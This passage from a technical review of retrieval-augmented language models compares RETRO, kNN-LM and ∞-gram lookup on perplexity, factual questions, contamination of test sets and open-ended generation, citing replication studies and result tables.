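| Biomedical articles | 0.588 | 0.419 | 0.690 | 0.579 | 0.512 |
| Patents | 0.603 | 0.583 | 0.566 | 0.537 | 0.545 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.177 | 1.164 | 1.371 | 1.037 | 1.135 |
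| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.200 | 1.178 | 0.946 | 0.857 | 1.081 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.774 | 0.670 | 0.811 | 0.705 | 0.694 |
| Average without GitHub and Gutenberg | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.716 | 0.720 |

DeepMind's network with 7 billion weights and no retrieval (first column) had already beaten GPT-3 on nine of the 16 parts and on average, so most of RETRO's success against a model 25 times its size can be explained without retrieval. RETRO did need retrieval to overtake Jurassic-1 and Gopher, but its whole lead in the average comes from two parts, code files and old books, which are often copied and so are likely to appear in a large corpus. Without those two parts, RETRO is practically level with Jurassic-1 and Gopher, which is still remarkable for a model so much smaller.

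Retrieval hardly helped on the mathematics exercises and chat logs, and Jurassic-1 did better on both. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages weren't useful, either because the corpus lacked suitable text or because the search missed it. For mathematics, another, simpler reason is that a worked example with different numbers doesn't contain the answer.

The large models were also trained on far too little text for their size. GPT-3 and Gopher each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than RETRO did. DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla showed that a given amount of training computation produces the best model when the amount of text grows along with the number of weights. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists later models with about a billion weights, such as TinyLlama and SmolLM2, that compete with larger open models because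 they trained longer and on better-chosen text. A good small model today would therefore outperform GPT-3 on many of these texts without retrieval.

So the factor of 25 is a poor guide to what retrieval contributes. The comparison between networks of the same design and training is a better guide, and it has partly held up.

### Questions that need a fact

Borgeaud and colleagues also tested RETRO on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. They trained the 7.5-billion-weight model further on this task and gave it 20 Wikipedia passages for each question, which a separate search system chose. It answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for the 7-billion-weight network without passages. A rival system, Fusion-in-Decoder, reached 51.4% with similar passages, and an improved version reached 54.7%.

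Borgeaud and colleagues think RETRO does worse than Fusion-in-Decoder because of how it uses its encoder. Fusion-in-Decoder builds on T5, whose original training made it rely heavily on its encoder. RETRO's main network can already predict most text without its encoder, so it probably relies on the retrieved passages less than these questions require.

An experiment at NVIDIA supports this explanation. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, built their own version of RETRO because DeepMind had not released its code. It scored 40.9% on Natural Questions. They then put the best passage directly in front of the question, where the main network reads it like any other text, and gave only the remaining passages to the encoder. The score rose to 54.1%. An ordinary network with no encoder, trained on questions with passages in front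 of them, reached 50.9%.

### Switching lookup off

RETRO can run without retrieved passages by skipping cross-attention, which leaves an ordinary transformer. Run this way, it did about as well as a transformer trained without retrieval, even though being able to look facts up during training could have led it to memorize fewer of them. Without retrieval, the 7.5-billion-weight RETRO scored 0.78 on C4, 0.65 on the new Wikipedia articles and 10.40 in perplexity on WikiText-103, compared with 0.78, 0.65 and 10.65 for the transformer trained without it.

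On average, then, RETRO's weights held about as much knowledge as those of an ordinary network, and the corpus added to it. This is probably because the network still had to learn to predict without help during training. The first 64 tokens of every training text had no retrieved passages, and the passages for the rest often contained nothing useful. However, these scores average over all tokens, so they could miss a loss of knowledge limited to rare facts.

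Borgeaud and colleagues also added lookup to a finished network, which they call retrofitting. They froze all the original weights and trained only the new encoder and cross-attention, which make up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. This took 3% as much text as the original training, and the result was almost as good as a RETRO model trained from scratch. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from learning to read passages, without the network having to store less.

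RETRO shows that retrieving text from a corpus can substitute for adding weights to a model, but not that it can replace the knowledge the network would otherwise store, because RETRO did not free any capacity in the weights.

### Replications

Wang and colleagues trained RETRO and ordinary GPT-style networks from scratch on the same 330 billion tokens, which also served as the retrieval database. They tested both on held-out text and on nine standard tasks, mostly common sense and reading comprehension, without further training on those tasks.

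| Weights | Perplexity without lookup | Perplexity with lookup | Average accuracy without lookup | Average accuracy with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 million | 17.76 | 12.99 | 46.7% | 47.4% |
| 410 million | 13.18 | 10.06 | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 10.18 | 8.10 | 54.3% | 55.0% |

The smallest model with retrieval had about the same perplexity as the middle one without it, and the middle one with retrieval had about the same perplexity as the largest without it. Retrieval therefore helped about as much as having three or four times as many weights, rather than ten times as many. The smaller database may be one reason for the difference.

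With lookup, the smaller network matched the larger one's perplexity but not its accuracy. Going from 148 million weights to 410 million raised accuracy by 3.3 points, whereas adding lookup to the smaller network raised it by 0.7. At 9.5 billion weights, lookup added half a point on average. It raised the score by 3.4 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and lowered it by 1.7 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Few of the nine tasks depend on obscure facts, where lookup should help most, but the larger network still improved on them more than the smaller one with lookup did.

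The networks did learn to cope with irrelevant text by training with retrieval. When Wang and colleagues gave a GPT network trained without retrieval the best-matching passage from RETRO's database before each task, its average accuracy fell to about 24.5%.

The largest RETRO model also came from NVIDIA. *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) started with a GPT model with 43 billion weights that had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, added an encoder and cross-attention, and continued training on another 100 billion tokens while retrieving from 1.2 trillion tokens. Training the resulting 48-billion-weight model took only 2.6% more computing time than training an ordinary model on the same text. Across several sizes, the RETRO versions had perplexities comparable to those of GPT models with four times as many weights, and this advantage did not shrink between 8 billion and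 48 billion weights.

This is the best available answer to the objection about undertraining. The 8-billion-weight model had trained on more than 100 tokens per weight, so it was not undertrained, and retrieval still helped it about as much as making it four times larger. However, the test text was a held-out 1% of the same corpus, which favours retrieval.

The group then trained the model to follow instructions and had it answer questions using passages in the prompt. It scored 38.6% on Natural Questions, compared with 37.0% for an ordinary 43-billion-weight model with the same further training and passages. When the group switched off the encoder and cross-attention and left only the passages in the prompt, the model scored 38.9%. Other tasks showed the same pattern. Training with retrieval had made the main network better at answering from passages, with scores on short answers averaging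 7% higher, but the encoder and cross-attention, which distinguish RETRO from an ordinary transformer, no longer contributed anything.

*InstructRetro* also includes the most direct comparison between the original RETRO and GPT-3 on tasks. Without further training on questions, RETRO 7.5B correctly answered 8.9% of Natural Questions and 36.0% of TriviaQA, while GPT-3 answered 14.6% and 64.3%. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions, so part of the difference may come from how they phrase answers. Still, RETRO matched GPT-3 on perplexity but did much worse on factual questions, where a corpus should help most.

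### Retrieval during training since 2024

No developer appears to have published a larger RETRO model since then. NVIDIA added RETRO to its public training software, and its guide, *RETRO Model*, still describes retrieval as a more efficient way to store facts than weights. Researchers have mostly moved to studying RETRO in ways that take less compute. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) adds RETRO's layers to an existing GPT-style model and continues training it, on the grounds that strong open models make this more realistic than starting from scratch.

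Newer work on pretraining keeps the idea of outside memory but drops RETRO's architecture. In *Search From the Start* (2026), an ordinary language model learns from the start of training to write its own search queries and base its text on the retrieved passages. RETRO always searches with its last 64 tokens, whether or not they are relevant to the fact it needs next. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) replaces the passages with blocks of learned weights that the model fetches as needed.

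Singh and colleagues tested how the benefit of retrieval varies with model size. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then put five retrieved passages before each test question. On most of their nine question sets, the passages raised the probability of the correct answer more for small models than for large ones, as the older perplexity results would suggest. On multiple-choice questions, however, the larger and better-trained models gained more accuracy.

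Retrieval can improve a small network's perplexity more than a larger network's, yet help only the larger one choose the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retrieved passages raise a small network's probability for the right answer from 0.01 to 0.05 and for a wrong answer from 0.02 to 0.06. The right answer becomes five times as probable, which greatly improves perplexity, but the network still chooses the wrong one. In a larger network, the passages might raise the right answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.40 while the wrong one's stays at 0.35. Perplexity improves much less, but the network now chooses the right answer.

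Singh and colleagues also filled the database with text the networks had already trained on. For networks with 728 million weights or more, this kept 72% to 92% of the gain from new text. As with RETRO, much of the benefit came from retrieving text that the network had already seen in training. The effect of new text was largest in networks that had trained on little text for their size, and it generally approached zero as training increased. These were small networks with a simple search system, and Singh and colleagues warn that better search would probably raise the gains. In their tests, better queries improved retrieval on factual questions but changed little elsewhere, which suggests that the network itself is the limitation on reasoning tasks.

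## Do the gains hold on text that is not in the corpus?

When a corpus contains a copy of a test document, lookup can predict the document almost perfectly. After a few tokens the copy is usually the only match left, so the ∞-gram model gives the right next token a probability of 1. If the ∞-gram model has an interpolation weight of 0.7, the final probability of each such token is at least 0.7, and its loss is at most 0.51 bits.

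A few copies are enough to distort a score. Suppose that 5% of the test tokens come from copied documents, that the network alone needs 2.22 bits per token throughout, and that lookup changes nothing on the other 95%. The average cost falls to at most

0.95 × 2.22 + 0.05 × 0.51 = 2.135 bits

and perplexity falls from 4.66 to 4.39. Lookup appears to close 7% of the gap to a perfect score of 1, although it has only found copies of the test.

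Such copies are common. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Smith and Elazar, 2024) compared 1,000-token documents from the Pile's validation set with the Pile's training set. It found that 2.4% of the documents appeared there in full, 13.6% shared a run of 100 tokens with the training set, and 25.0% shared a run of 50. A network that trains on the copies also benefits from them, but usually less than retrieval does, because training often fails to store text that appears only once or twice.

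### Removing the test from the corpus

Researchers therefore decontaminate a reference corpus before testing with it, by removing documents that share too much text with the test set. Liu and colleagues checked every document in their two corpora and dropped it if at least 80% of its 13-grams (runs of 13 tokens) also occurred in the Pile's validation and test sets. This removed 1.3 million of the Pile's 211 million training documents and 730,000 of RedPajama's 931 million. Most of the removed documents were program code.

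The filter removed 53,195 documents from RedPajama's copy of C4 but none from its 476 million other web pages, although both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Zero is surprisingly low for so much text, so some copies may have stayed in.

The 80% rule also misses some copies of test text. If a web page reprints a 1,000-token test article in full and adds 500 tokens of comments, the article supplies only 988 of the page's 1,488 13-grams, or 66%, so the page stays in the corpus with the whole article in it. Small edits can also let a copy through, because changing one token breaks up to 13 of the 13-grams. Sixteen changed tokens, spread evenly through a 1,000-token copy, bring the share of matching 13-grams below 80%. The filter also misses paraphrases and translations.

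A stricter rule would remove text that nobody copied from the test. Thousands of unrelated program files begin with the same licence notice, court opinions quote the same statutes, and newspapers reprint the same press release. Liu and colleagues ask whether an identical sentence is contamination or a quotation that would also occur in real use. The question has no clear answer, and they follow standard practice. Someone writing a court opinion with a language model would benefit from a corpus that contains the statute, so deleting every repeated passage would underestimate how much lookup helps.

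RETRO's continuation of *Hamlet* is an example of text that a model can only know by having a copy. The search found the scene, and Borgeaud and colleagues note that RETRO handled differences in layout between the prompt and the retrieved text. This is what a user who asks for the next lines of the play wants, but as a test of prediction it shows only that the corpus contains *Hamlet*.

A more serious case is RETRO's score on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103. Borgeaud and colleagues removed the collection's validation and test articles from the Wikipedia part of their corpus. In the rest, they removed documents that were at least 80% similar to a test document, again judged by 13-grams. They then tested the same RETRO model with different amounts of text to search:

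| Text searched | Tokens | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 1% of DeepMind's corpus | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| 10% of DeepMind's corpus | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| All of DeepMind's corpus | 1.79 trillion | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 3.92 would be extraordinary for a small network, since the best earlier score in the paper's comparison was 10.81, from a much larger model. But the gains do not look like ordinary learning from related text. Going from 1% of the corpus to 10% reduced the loss by 0.44 bits per token, while going from 10% to all of it reduced it by 1.93 bits. Copies of the test articles in the corpus would produce such a jump. Websites often reprint Wikipedia articles, and a reprint in the full corpus has only a one in ten chance of being in a 10% sample. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute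 the low perplexity partly to overlap that their filter missed. They do not say how much of the gain it explains, so 3.92 is of little use as a measure of what retrieval adds.

### How long the match is

Even after decontamination, the ∞-gram model predicts best where the text repeats long strings from the corpus. On human-written documents, Liu and colleagues found that it predicted 47% of all tokens correctly, and more than 75% of those with an effective n of 16 or more. Among sparse estimates, accuracy exceeded 80% when the effective n was 14 or more. How often the matched text occurred in the corpus made little difference to accuracy.

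An effective n of 16 means that the last 15 tokens also occur in the corpus, in the same order. A match that long rarely happens by chance. The writer is usually quoting something, following a set formula or reproducing an earlier version of the same document. Lookup is most reliable on these tokens, and they are also the hardest to classify as natural quotation or leaked test text.

Most matches are shorter, and in those cases the model mainly finishes names and phrases already begun in the passage. Lookup can do little more than that on text that is not in the corpus.

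### The dispute over RETRO

Whether RETRO does more than copy is a matter of dispute. Borgeaud and colleagues tried to settle it by scoring the model separately on text that resembled the corpus less:

1. They cut the test text into chunks of at most 64 tokens and retrieved the ten closest passages in the training data for each chunk.
2. They found the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of those passages.
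3. They calculated the average loss over only the chunks whose longest shared run stayed under a limit, and then lowered the limit.

On C4 and WikiText-103, both RETRO and the ordinary network did worse as the limit on overlap with the retrieved passages fell, and RETRO's advantage shrank. But RETRO stayed ahead even on chunks that shared fewer than 8 consecutive tokens with those passages. It also had a small, steady advantage on news summaries that were not in the corpus. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that leaked text accounts for only a modest part of the gain and that RETRO can generalize from what it retrieves.

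Norlund and colleagues replied in 2023 that a limit of 8 tokens is too generous, because copying even a few words can help a great deal. They rebuilt RETRO and sorted individual tokens, not whole chunks, by overlap. A token's overlap was the length of the longest run of tokens ending there that also appeared in a retrieved passage. Suppose the passage contains "she won the US Open in September" and the test text reads "he won the US Open without". If each word is one token, then "won" has an overlap of 1, "the" 2, "US" 3 and "Open" 4, while "he" and "without" have none.

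Retrieval reduced the average loss by 11% overall, by 42% on program code and by 3% on Wikipedia. Almost all of the improvement came from tokens with some overlap, while tokens with no overlap became slightly harder to predict on balance. The average loss with retrieval also fell steeply as overlap grew, and at an overlap of 5 it was 6% of the loss on tokens with none. Norlund and colleagues took this as a sign that RETRO switches to copying once the preceding words match a passage. In the example, the chunk would have passed the 8-token test, although the model could have copied "Open" from the passage.

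The experiment had limits. The model had 425 million weights, one of RETRO's smaller sizes, and the corpus had 52 billion tokens, about 2.5% as many as in the original paper. Norlund and colleagues lacked the resources to train an ordinary network for comparison, so they used the same model with retrieval switched off. In the original paper, RETRO with retrieval off scored almost the same as an ordinary network. The new experiment's data also contained many exact duplicates, which inflated the total gain but cannot explain why predictions did not improve on tokens without overlap.

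"Overlap" includes successful lookups of facts as well as leakage, because a passage that supplies a missing name or date normally contains it. For example, the network that learned to predict *Publishers Weekly* in an article about a new novel did so from passages that mentioned the magazine. The evidence of Norlund and colleagues therefore does not show that RETRO's gain came from leaked test documents. It does suggest that retrieved passages help little with words they do not contain, which would limit what a small network can gain in reasoning or understanding. Copying the right word may still be enough for a system that is only meant to store facts outside the weights.

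### The same question for kNN-LM

kNN-LM matches contexts by similarity, so in principle it can use text that shares few exact words with the test. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, tested this by deleting parts of the datastore. Wherever the stored text shared a run of 8 or more words with the test text, they removed the run and the text around it, a window of 200 tokens. They did this for WikiText-103 and for PG-19, a collection of old books. In both cases the datastore held only text on which the network had trained.

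| Test text | Network alone | With full datastore | With overlaps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| PG-19 books | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

With the overlaps removed, kNN-LM lost about three-quarters of its perplexity gain on Wikipedia articles but kept 85% of its gain on books. This is probably because WikiText-103 contains a good deal of duplicated text, while books repeat one another much less. The finding also matters for the original kNN-LM results, most of which came from Wikipedia.

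Some of the examples from the books have no long copy in the corpus. In one, from a 1912 novel by Saki, a character speaks soothingly, "laying his hand affectionately" on someone. The search found the same phrase in a similar scene from a 1908 novel. The two passages share a stock gesture and a few words, but no facts.

Drozdov and colleagues also let λ vary with the similarity of the closest stored context, giving close matches more weight. This lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50. With the overlaps removed, the change made almost no difference (18.03 against 18.05), so on this kind of text much of the benefit of giving close matches more weight came from near-copies.

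### Text written after the corpus

The cleanest way to exclude leaks is to test on text newer than the corpus. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 13 billion weights on Wikipedia articles added between April and August 2023, after both the Pile and RedPajama were collected, and searched the two corpora together. In the main tests on the Pile, the same network and corpora had closed 23% of the gap.

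They mixed the predictions in two ways. One used fixed interpolation weights. The other used a random forest, which combines many small decision trees, to choose the weight λ for each token based on the lengths of the matches and how often each matched sequence occurred in the corpus.

| Month in 2023 | Simple: gap closed | Simple: perplexity without and with lookup | Forest: gap closed | Forest: perplexity without and with lookup |
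|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3% | 5.64 and 5.48 | 20% | 5.86 and 4.89 |
| May | 4% | 5.43 and 5.27 | 6% | 6.01 and 5.70 |
| June | 6% | 5.49 and 5.21 | 17% | 5.69 and 4.87 |
| July | 0% | 4.93 and 4.93 | 3% | 4.91 and 4.78 |
| August | 5% | 4.64 and 4.46 | 8% | 4.81 and 4.50 |

With simple mixing, lookup closed between 0% and 6% of the gap, which averages about a sixth of the gain on the Pile. The learned rule closed between 3% and 20%. It can give long matches more weight and ignore short ones, which probably matters more on new text, where long matches are rarer.

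The network's own perplexity differs between the two halves of the table, by as much as 0.58 for May, although it should not depend on how its predictions are later mixed. Liu and colleagues give no reason. A likely explanation is that the forest had to learn from some of the articles, which left a different and smaller set for the test. If so, the two halves describe different text, and some of the difference between 3% and 20% may come from which articles remained. The large swings from month to month also suggest small samples. The learned rule probably helps, but the table does not show by how much.

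The kind of text may explain part of the fall from 23%, since the Pile also contains code, patents and legal opinions, but it probably does not explain all of it. Lookup closed 24% of the gap on older Wikipedia articles for the SILO network whose training data included Wikipedia, although that network had a tenth as many weights as this Llama 2.

RETRO's test on new text was smaller, using 23 Wikipedia articles from September 2021 on subjects such as Hurricane Ida and the tennis player Emma Raducanu. Borgeaud and colleagues excluded articles that relied heavily on standard templates, because a new article can contain old text. Retrieval reduced the largest model's bits per byte by about 6% on the 23 articles, compared with 15% on web pages from C4. Simple mixing with the ∞-gram model saved at most 3% of bits in any month, and the learned rule saved between 2% and 10%. RETRO had learned during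 training when to use a passage, which may explain why it kept more of its gain than simple mixing with a fixed weight did.

All these tests froze the corpus, which puts lookup at a disadvantage in one respect. Anyone can add documents to a corpus every day, including the news reports that a new Wikipedia article draws on, while adding that information to a network's weights requires more training. The tests therefore measure how far an old corpus helps with new text, and an up-to-date corpus should do better.

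### How much of ordinary text is new

The answer depends on sequence length, because short sequences in new text are more likely than long ones to be in the corpus already. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (*How much do language models copy from their training data?*, 2021) compared the test articles of WikiText-103 with its training articles, about 100 million words. Only 6% of the two-word sequences in the test articles were new, compared with 31% of the three-word sequences. A much larger corpus covers longer sequences. In the decontaminated Pile, which has 360 billion tokens, the median effective n is 7. This means that for at least half of the tokens in a new document, the six tokens before them already appear as a sequence somewhere in the corpus.

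Long word sequences in human writing should almost never appear in the training corpus, but test sets often contain many that do. McCoy and colleagues compared the test articles with text written by language models. Sequences of more than six words were more often new in the models' text than in the human articles. Merrill and colleagues saw the same on the Pile. They blamed contamination, since they expected long overlaps to be extremely unlikely in natural text, and used documents written after the Pile as a fairer sample of human writing.

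That expectation holds better for prose than for code. One model-generated 64-token sequence, a standard list of Linux libraries for a program to load, occurs 213,000 times in the Pile. Anyone who writes a similar program will probably include the same list. Much of the long overlap in code is presumably of this kind, which is consistent with the large gains from retrieval on code.

A rare sequence of words also doesn't necessarily express a new idea. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) measures the novelty of expressions by their ∞-gram perplexity in the training corpora of OLMo, a family of open models, and compares it with readers' judgments. The paper argues for looking beyond such measures when judging creativity.

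### When the test questions leak

The perplexity tests use running text, but lookup methods are also tested on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Xu and colleagues used their compressed index, Infini-gram mini, to search large web corpora for the contents of 24 benchmarks. They report that up to 74.2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appeared in a web crawl. The table shows some of the updated figures from their *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, as percentages of each benchmark's entries.

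| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | April 2025 crawl | May 2025 crawl | June 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| MGSM (GSM8K problems in other languages) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 6.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 28.4 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

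The 74.2% comes from a single monthly crawl. GSM8K and MGSM rose and fell together, so the jump probably came from one or a few websites that posted the problems. MMLU is more concerning because its questions appear in every corpus, including DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text for training language models. SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia passages, so its high figure may come from reprints of those passages rather than leaked questions.

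A leaked question does not always come with a correct answer. In a crawl from January 2025, most of the leaked GSM8K problems came from a dataset that tests whether models can spot mistakes. Its solutions were deliberately wrong, so a method that copied them would do worse. However, the search finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, so it misses reworded questions.

Leaked test examples may do less harm to models that keep their knowledge in weights. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) dispute the common assumption that a small amount of contamination invalidates benchmark results. They trained networks of up to 1.6 billion weights on up to 40 billion tokens and showed them the leaked examples up to 144 times. A network can forget a leaked question as it trains on other text, just as it forgets a rarely mentioned fact.

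A searchable corpus keeps all of its text. The ∞-gram model finds a test question that occurs once in 1.4 trillion tokens as easily as a common phrase, and it can predict the rest from that single occurrence. Contamination that hardly affects an ordinary network can therefore give the same network a large advantage once it can search, so a fair comparison of the network with and without search needs a cleaner corpus than the usual training filters produce.

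## Does lower perplexity bring better answers and better writing?

When developers train a language model on more text, its perplexity falls and its scores on other tasks usually rise. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, note that researchers who scale up models rely on this link and focus almost entirely on perplexity as a sign of general ability. But training lowers perplexity by changing the weights, which the model uses for every task. kNN-LM and the ∞-gram model change only the final probabilities, so the same drop in perplexity could come with much less improvement on other tasks. NVIDIA's RETRO models, which take retrieved text as input, had already matched the perplexity of larger networks without matching their accuracy.

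### Lower perplexity, slightly worse answers

Geng and colleagues added kNN-LM to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and built two datastores for each. The "Wiki" datastore held 610 million tokens, mostly news, with 140 million tokens of Wikipedia. The "Math" datastore held 200 million tokens from nearly 4,000 mathematics textbooks. They chose the settings that gave the lowest perplexity, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3, and kept those settings for every task.

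The table shows perplexity per word on Wikipedia articles and on mathematics textbooks outside the datastores.

| Model | Wikipedia: alone | With Wiki | With Math | Textbooks: alone | With Wiki | With Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 | 7.90 | 8.75 | 7.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.70 | 9.32 | 10.37 | 5.36 | 6.03 | 5.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.72 | 9.29 | 10.49 | 5.64 | 6.41 | 5.59 |

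In every case, the matching datastore lowered perplexity and the mismatched one raised it. Liu and colleagues had found that irrelevant text in the ∞-gram model's corpus did no harm, but their corpus also contained plenty of relevant text.

Geng and colleagues then tried nine simple classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. On each task, at least one combination of model and datastore scored higher than the model alone. Most gains were small, and some scores fell. For example, Llama 2's score on customer reviews rose from 74.55% to 76.95% with the Wiki datastore, while Llama 3's score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 70.76% to 61.37%.

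Some of the gains were also accidental. In one test, Llama 2 had to complete "The sentence has a tone that is" after a favourable comment about something "humorous, artsy, and even cute". Without retrieval, it wrongly answered that the tone was negative. With the Math datastore, it answered correctly, partly because of a stored passage about how researchers had coded their data, in which "higher scores indicate a more" was followed by "positive".

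On eleven harder sets of questions, which need knowledge, common sense or calculation, lookup mostly lowered the scores. With three models and two datastores, there were 66 comparisons with the model alone. Scores fell in 56 of them, rose in nine and stayed the same in one. Here are the results for two of the models, in per cent:

| Questions | Llama 2 alone | With Wiki | With Math | Llama 3 alone | With Wiki | With Math |
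|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual) | 23.18 | 22.53 | 21.14 | 23.64 | 24.00 | 23.04 |
| HotpotQA (two linked facts) | 22.72 | 22.53 | 21.26 | 25.14 | 24.48 | 24.63 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39.22 | 38.68 | 38.53 | 42.67 | 42.32 | 42.46 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 64.46 | 63.67 | 63.54 | 65.99 | 64.71 | 65.15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.83 | 12.05 | 13.48 | 45.72 | 44.28 | 45.63 |
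| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed puzzles) | 30.69 | 32.08 | 30.82 | 39.67 | 39.01 | 39.92 |

Most of the drops in score were smaller than one percentage point, so mixing in lookup did limited damage. But if lower perplexity had improved general ability, the scores should have risen. Even textbooks full of worked exercises did not help with school mathematics. The largest drop in the table was Llama 2's on GSM8K with the Wiki datastore.

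Geng and colleagues also checked whether they had chosen the wrong λ. They took a small set of questions with known answers from HotpotQA and from OpenBookQA, which contains multiple-choice science questions, and searched for the λ that made the right answers most probable. The search started at 0.5 and moved steadily down to nearly zero, which amounts to switching lookup off.

### Two facts and one vote

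One HotpotQA question asks which American character actor starred in the television series *Stargate SG-1* and was a guest in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The model alone correctly answered Don S. Davis. With lookup, it answered Michael Shanks, another *Stargate* actor. The retrieved contexts printed in the paper are all about *Stargate*. One ends partway through a list of the regular cast, at "Richard Dean Anderson, Amanda Tapping," and the token stored with it is "Michael".

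Finding passages about both programmes would not have solved the problem. Suppose that the search returns ten neighbours at equal distances, six from passages about *Stargate* and four from passages about *Twin Peaks*, with these invented votes:

| First name | Votes from *Stargate* passages | Votes from *Twin Peaks* passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Miguel | 0 | 3 | 3 |
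| Don | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Richard | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only "Don" has votes from both groups, but kNN-LM adds the votes up and so ranks "Michael" or "Miguel" higher. Finding the actor in both groups would take something like multiplication, since 1 × 1 is more than 3 × 0, and the method has no such step. A single stored entry can't contain the combination either, unless some passage mentions both programmes, because the network computed each entry while reading one passage.

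Other errors occurred when the search matched the form of a question but not its meaning. One puzzle lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asks for the number of instruments. The search found contexts followed by a number, such as the completion time of a set of scheduled tasks, and the model answered 10 instead of 11. In another case, the model correctly named Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK without lookup, but with lookup it chose Asda, which had followed the words "Supermarket giant" in a news story.

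### When the right answer is always among the neighbours

The search could still have caused these failures. To rule that out, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the tests' questions and answers, so that the right answer was always among the retrieved neighbours. Without lookup, the model's results match those of Llama 3 8B.

| Questions | Perplexity alone | With perfect lookup | Score alone | With perfect lookup |
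|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.8% | 95.6% |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.1% | 49.9% |

Perplexity fell by more than 90% on all three sets, but the model scored below 50% on the two where it had to write the answer. The score for written answers appears to measure how many tokens they share with the correct ones. Geng and colleagues conclude that better search would help a good deal, but that failed retrieval cannot explain all the errors.

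Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the small λ. Suppose that the network gives a wrong token a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.01, and that lookup puts all its probability on the right token. With λ at 0.2, the mixture gives

wrong token: 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48

right token: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

The right token's surprisal falls from 6.6 bits to 2.3, a large improvement in perplexity, but the wrong token is still more than twice as likely. A perfect lookup changes the model's first choice only if the network's probability for the wrong token exceeded its probability for the right one by less than λ / (1 − λ), which is 0.25 here. Wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions are easier to correct because the program compares only the listed options, which may all have such low probabilities that a small increase is enough.

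The oracle test therefore measures both reasoning and how little a small λ can change the output when the network is confident in a wrong answer. A larger λ would correct more of these errors, but it would also give more weight to bad results from an ordinary search.

### Writing with a mixture

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether lookup makes a model write better. They used a GPT-2 with 117 million weights, further trained on Wikipedia articles. Adding kNN-LM lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 14.8 to 12.6. They then gave the model the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 passages and had it write the next 150, with and without lookup.

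No automatic measure showed a clear improvement. MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text statistically, rose from 0.773 to 0.793 with lookup. But text written with lookup was less predictable to the larger GPT-3, with a perplexity of 14.8, against 13.1 without lookup. A score for relevance to the opening did not change. Names in the generated text matched those in the real continuation no better with lookup, although copying from Wikipedia might have helped with names. The results were similar for TRIME, a system with 247 million weights that learns to use lookup during training.

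Three English teachers and editors then each compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the text written without lookup 51% of the time, and all three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs. That is too few judgments to detect a small difference. Both versions made serious mistakes. In one continuation, plain GPT-2 described a person born in 1584 as still alive in 1742, and in another, kNN-LM described a northbound road as curving both northeast and northwest.

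The researchers traced part of the problem to how perplexity averages over tokens. Lookup raised the probability of the actual next token in only 42% of cases and lowered it in the rest. Average perplexity still fell because a few very large gains outweighed many small losses.

When a model generates text, a small loss in bits can do more harm than its size suggests. Sampling a token from the mixture is equivalent to first choosing at random between the network and lookup, then sampling from the one chosen. With λ at 0.25, about three tokens in four come from the network and one in four from lookup, though this is only approximate because the main experiment excluded the least likely tokens. A continuation of 150 tokens therefore contains about 37 from lookup. If one in fifty of those made no sense in context, more than half of the continuations would contain at least one. Raising the right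 token's probability from 0.001 to 0.25 greatly improves perplexity, but a model generating text would still miss that token three times out of four.

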